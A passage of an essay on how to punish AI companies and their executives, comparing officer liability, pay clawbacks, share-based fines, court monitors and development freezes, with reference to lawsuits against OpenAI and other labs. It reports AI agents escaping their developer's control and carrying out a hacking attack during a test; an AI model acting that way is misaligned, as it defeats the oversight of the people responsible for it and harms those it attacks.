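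Prosecutors can avoid the problem of proof if the law does not require a guilty mind. In the early 1970s inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The company pleaded guilty to exposing food to contamination. Its president, John Park, went to trial and argued that he had left sanitation to people he trusted. The jury convicted him, and in 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. His fine was $250. The law did not require that anyone fall ill, so a similar rule for AI would apply after a near miss. A retributivist could accept Park's conviction only because inspectors had already written to him about rodents in another warehouse, since otherwise he would have been guilty only because of his job.

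British financial regulators use a less drastic approach. Since 2016, banks have had to tell them which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If something goes wrong in that part, the regulators can penalize the manager if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. If the laboratory had to name a manager responsible for getting safety findings to the board, the two-page rule would be her responsibility. She might still be merely careless, but she would have accepted the duty in advance and presumably been paid for it.

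### Scapegoats and indemnities

Prosecuting individuals can also punish the wrong people. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, prosecutors charged BP's two senior supervisors on the rig with manslaughter, but dropped those charges in 2015. One supervisor pleaded guilty to a minor pollution offence and received probation, and a jury acquitted the other of the same offence. No one went to prison. The supervisors were easy to identify because they had made decisions on the day of the disaster, whereas many people ashore had shared in the decisions that shaped the project.

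An AI company has a similar problem with its safety staff. The head of the laboratory's safety team knew more about the danger than anyone, and she wrote it down. If she also signed a release form because the board had decided to go ahead, a prosecutor could prove what she knew much more easily than what the directors knew. Punishing her would teach other safety teams to write less down.

The company may also end up paying what its officers owe. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, lets a company reimburse an officer who loses a lawsuit brought by an outsider, if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests. A chief executive who endangered a town so that his company could launch first might pass this test, because it mainly concerns his loyalty to the company. Massey had promised to cover Blankenship's legal costs. When the company's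 new owner stopped paying his lawyers, a Delaware judge ordered it to resume, months before his trial.

When a company reimburses an officer for a penalty, its shareholders pay, although the sanction was supposed to spare them. A legislature could forbid reimbursement for certain penalties, as US banking regulators do for penalties they impose on bank officers. A company cannot reimburse an officer for a year in prison in the same way. That is one reason to prefer prison for a reckless officer, but imprisoning an officer who was not reckless is much worse than fining one.

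Even prosecuting exactly the right people does not punish the company. If the chief executive went to prison, the laboratory would keep its lead over its competitor, and perhaps its two-page rule. Manuel Velasquez and David Rönnegard would not object, since they think only individuals can deserve punishment. A follower of Philip Pettit would think that the company was also at fault and had gone unpunished.

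### Taking back executives' pay

Companies can take back executives' bonuses, either under the executives' contracts or because a regulator requires it. At the US bank Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. By 2017 the board had taken back or cancelled about $135 million in pay from the former chief executive and the former head of the retail business, who had both profited from the targets. That was less than 5 percent of the $3 billion the bank paid in 2020 to settle criminal and civil investigations.

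In 2023 the US Justice Department began a pilot programme that cut a company's fine by the amount the company recovered from employees involved in a crime. W. Robert Thomas wants roughly this, because it gives the board a reason to move the loss from shareholders to culpable managers. Nasdaq's rules do less to make culpable managers pay. As a listed company, Anthropic must recover executives' bonuses if it has to correct its accounts, whether or not the executives were at fault, but the rules don't cover a bonus for releasing a dangerous model on time.

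Recovering pay is weakest as a sanction against the people who control frontier AI companies, because few of them depend on their pay. Altman reportedly received no shares when OpenAI restructured, and the company's charity paid him about $76,000 in 2023. Anthropic's founders are rich because they own shares in the company, and a rule about bonuses would not affect those shares. Recovering pay would work better against a head of product who received $2 million for meeting a launch date. It would also be a fairly precise punishment, since it would take away what she gained by ignoring the risk.

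### Fines paid in new shares

In 1981, John Coffee suggested a way around the deterrence trap he had described. A court would order a guilty company to create new shares and give them to a fund for victims of crime. The company would keep its cash, so it would not have to dismiss staff, raise prices or default on its loans. Existing shareholders would bear the loss, because each of their shares would become a smaller part of the company.

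To pay a $10 billion penalty this way, Anthropic, worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, would create about 122 million new shares, and each existing share would lose as much value as under a cash fine. Paying in shares has an advantage when the penalty is larger. Anthropic could not find $800 billion in cash, but it could in principle hand over 72 percent of its shares. The share price would fall as soon as investors expected this, so the fund would probably receive less than the court intended.

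Coffee also thought managers would fear such a fine because their stock options would lose value and because a single large shareholder could help someone take over the company. The loss of value would affect Anthropic's founders too, but their special share keeps them in control however many ordinary shares exist.

An economist worried about layoffs has good reason to like Coffee's equity fine, but it is a poor choice for a retributivist who wants to punish the company. The laboratory would keep its money, computers and researchers. It might find it a little harder to raise money or attract staff with shares, but otherwise only its owners would change. John Hasnas's complaint that corporate punishment passes through the company to its shareholders is doubtful for an ordinary fine, but nearly true of an equity fine. The new owners would also be exposed to the company's next penalty, as were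 the Californian wildfire victims who held PG&E shares.

### California's claim to profits and penalties

The Associated Press reports that California wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the conduct alleged in the state's complaint. Hasnas would not object in principle, since he thinks shareholders should return what they gained from wrongdoing. But the gain is hard to identify, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test and the model that did most of the damage was not for sale. OpenAI may have saved money or reached the market sooner by spending too little on containment, but a court would have to estimate both benefits. A company that still spends more than it earns may also have no overall profit to surrender, however much its carelessness helped it.

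The state is also asking for the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired unfairly, and for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 or so times that OpenAI says it lost control of its agents, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000. But California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and a judge could count misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations, most of which were copies of its written materials.

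A retributivist should find this an odd way to measure a punishment. A company would pay far more for misleading a million people about a small danger than for telling no one about an enormous one. The penalty could be proportionate to the deception, but it would match the danger from the agents only by coincidence. The court has yet to rule. If it imposes the penalty, OpenAI's owners would also bear the cost, as they would with any other fine.

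### Court-appointed monitors and ordered reform

California's third request is for changes to how OpenAI works. The suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The same idea appears in a law that Uthmeier proposed for Florida in September. He acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company behind bars", WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports, and suggested heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and possibly a suspension of business in the state.

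Uthmeier's proposal would make companies criminally liable when their AI products aid crimes. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that it would cover any company with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment or safety settings. Legislators will not consider it before March 2027 unless the governor calls a special session. FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* notes that nobody yet knows how prosecutors would decide that a chatbot had "participated" in a crime, or what legal standard they would have to meet. If the law required only that the chatbot helped, companies would be convicted regardless of what anyone knew.

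Mihailis Diamantis makes the fullest case for reform in his article "Clockwork Corporations" (2018). He argues that punishing a company should aim to correct the defects in its character, meaning the policies and practices that led to the crime. Instead of fining the company, a court would order it to fix these defects and would appoint someone to check that it did. The title alludes to *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state conditions a violent young man until the thought of violence makes him ill. Most people find this horrifying because it destroys something valuable in him, but Diamantis thinks a company has no inner life to violate, so a court may reform it by force.

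A monitor can change the practice at fault. At the laboratory, the monitor could abolish the two-page limit, send safety reports directly to the board and sit in on release decisions. Shareholders would pay the monitor's fees and the cost of slower releases, and managers would lose some of their freedom to run the company. Customers would probably gain from a safer product.

Probation with a monitor does not always work. In 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of breaking pipeline safety laws, after an explosion that killed eight people in San Bruno, California. The judge fined it the legal maximum of $3 million and put it on probation for five years under a monitor. During the probation its equipment started fires that killed more than 100 people. When the probation ended in 2022, Judge William Alsup, who had taken over the case, wrote that the court had failed to rehabilitate the company and called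 it "a continuing menace to California". PG&E's problem was much larger than one bad procedure, since it had thousands of miles of power lines through dry forest and years of neglected maintenance. An AI laboratory can change its release rules in a week, but a monitor would also need to understand systems that the laboratory's own researchers do not fully understand.

A harder problem for a retributivist is that an order to reform may not be a punishment, since a blameless company could receive the same order. It could become part of a punishment if a court imposed it because of a conviction, said so publicly and took control away from managers who wanted to keep it. But its severity would still depend on what needed fixing. A board that cynically ignored a warning might need one new rule, while a well-meaning company with outdated systems might need three years of expensive supervision.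 A company that repaired everything before the trial would need no order.

Diamantis can accept these results because he thinks punishment should depend on what the company is like now. A retributivist who thinks the laboratory deserves to suffer a loss for what it did cannot accept them. She could still ask for the order, as she might want a drunk driver to attend a course, but she would need a separate punishment as well. If she decides that a company can deserve only condemnation and a cure, she avoids most of the complaint about innocent shareholders, but little then distinguishes her position from a regulator's.

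### Stopping further development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They asked for an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The complaint rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state also invoked four days later. The nonprofits allege that five practices are unlawful, including releasing systems that can escape their developers' control and using AI to build more capable AI (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*). As of 13 November no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

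The nonprofits may have trouble getting a ruling on safety. Under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a threat to its mission. The nonprofits can argue that they did so, but the companies will probably challenge that argument.

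Other plaintiffs want narrower orders. On 28 September Florida asked its court to stop OpenAI temporarily from developing new models until it had additional safety measures (Kveglis 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The request also covers Altman, and the measures would come from a third party (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They want financial penalties and an order against developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that those models share human values (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

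People could keep using ChatGPT and Claude during a freeze. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building new* explains that the nonprofits are trying to stop future models, not existing subscriptions. A freeze would hurt researchers with nothing to train, customers waiting for a better model, and above all investors, who bought shares expecting much more capable systems. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the hundreds of billions of dollars it has promised them. A freeze could easily cost shareholders more than any fine now before a court.

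The order would also affect companies unevenly. Each company would have to stop at its own best model, so whichever was ahead when the order was issued would stay ahead of those that had held back out of caution. Developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could continue.

A freeze can still be justified even if some of the five companies don't deserve it. Its supporters can defend it as doctors defend quarantine, which restricts people who have done nothing wrong because they may be dangerous to others. Some of the companies might even welcome an order that also bound their competitors. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all supported an industrywide slowdown in October, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. But a separate lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of illegally agreeing to slow down, as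 Bot Mutiny notes. A judge's order would let them slow down without the risk of being accused of an illegal agreement.

A quarantine is not a punishment, though. OpenAI had itself paused training of its most capable models by the end of September, and its spokesperson said it would not resume without additional safeguards. If the judge in Florida's case had ordered the same pause, the company would have lost the same time. The order would condemn OpenAI only if the judge issued it because the company had done something wrong, but Florida's request concerns what OpenAI might do next.

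A court could impose a freeze as a punishment if it found a particular company reckless and set a fixed period. The Federal Reserve did something like this to Wells Fargo over its sales scandal. In February 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until the bank improved its oversight, and it lifted the limit only in June 2025. The bank kept its customers and existing business, but it was held to that size for more than seven years while its rivals grew. Because the limit lasted until the bank had reformed, it was closer to Diamantis's sanction than to a sentence. A judge who wanted to punish would set the length according to how culpable the company was.

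The laboratory, for example, could be barred from releasing a new model for a year. It ignored the warning to gain three months on its competitor, so a year's delay would more than cancel that advantage. The delay would also pass the test that separates punishing a company from punishing its shareholders. If a charity repaid everything the pension fund lost, the laboratory would still be a year behind, and a company that wants to lead its field has reason to mind that. A year's delay is therefore a better answer to Hasnas than a fine, at least for a company that is trying to grow.

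The hospitals would wait longer for improvements, and some engineers would leave for companies that were still releasing models. The judge would also need to define "new model" precisely enough that the laboratory could not release one as an update. The competitor would gain a year's lead without showing that it was more careful. If it also had a habit of shortening its warnings, the sentence would not make the people near the treatment plants any safer.
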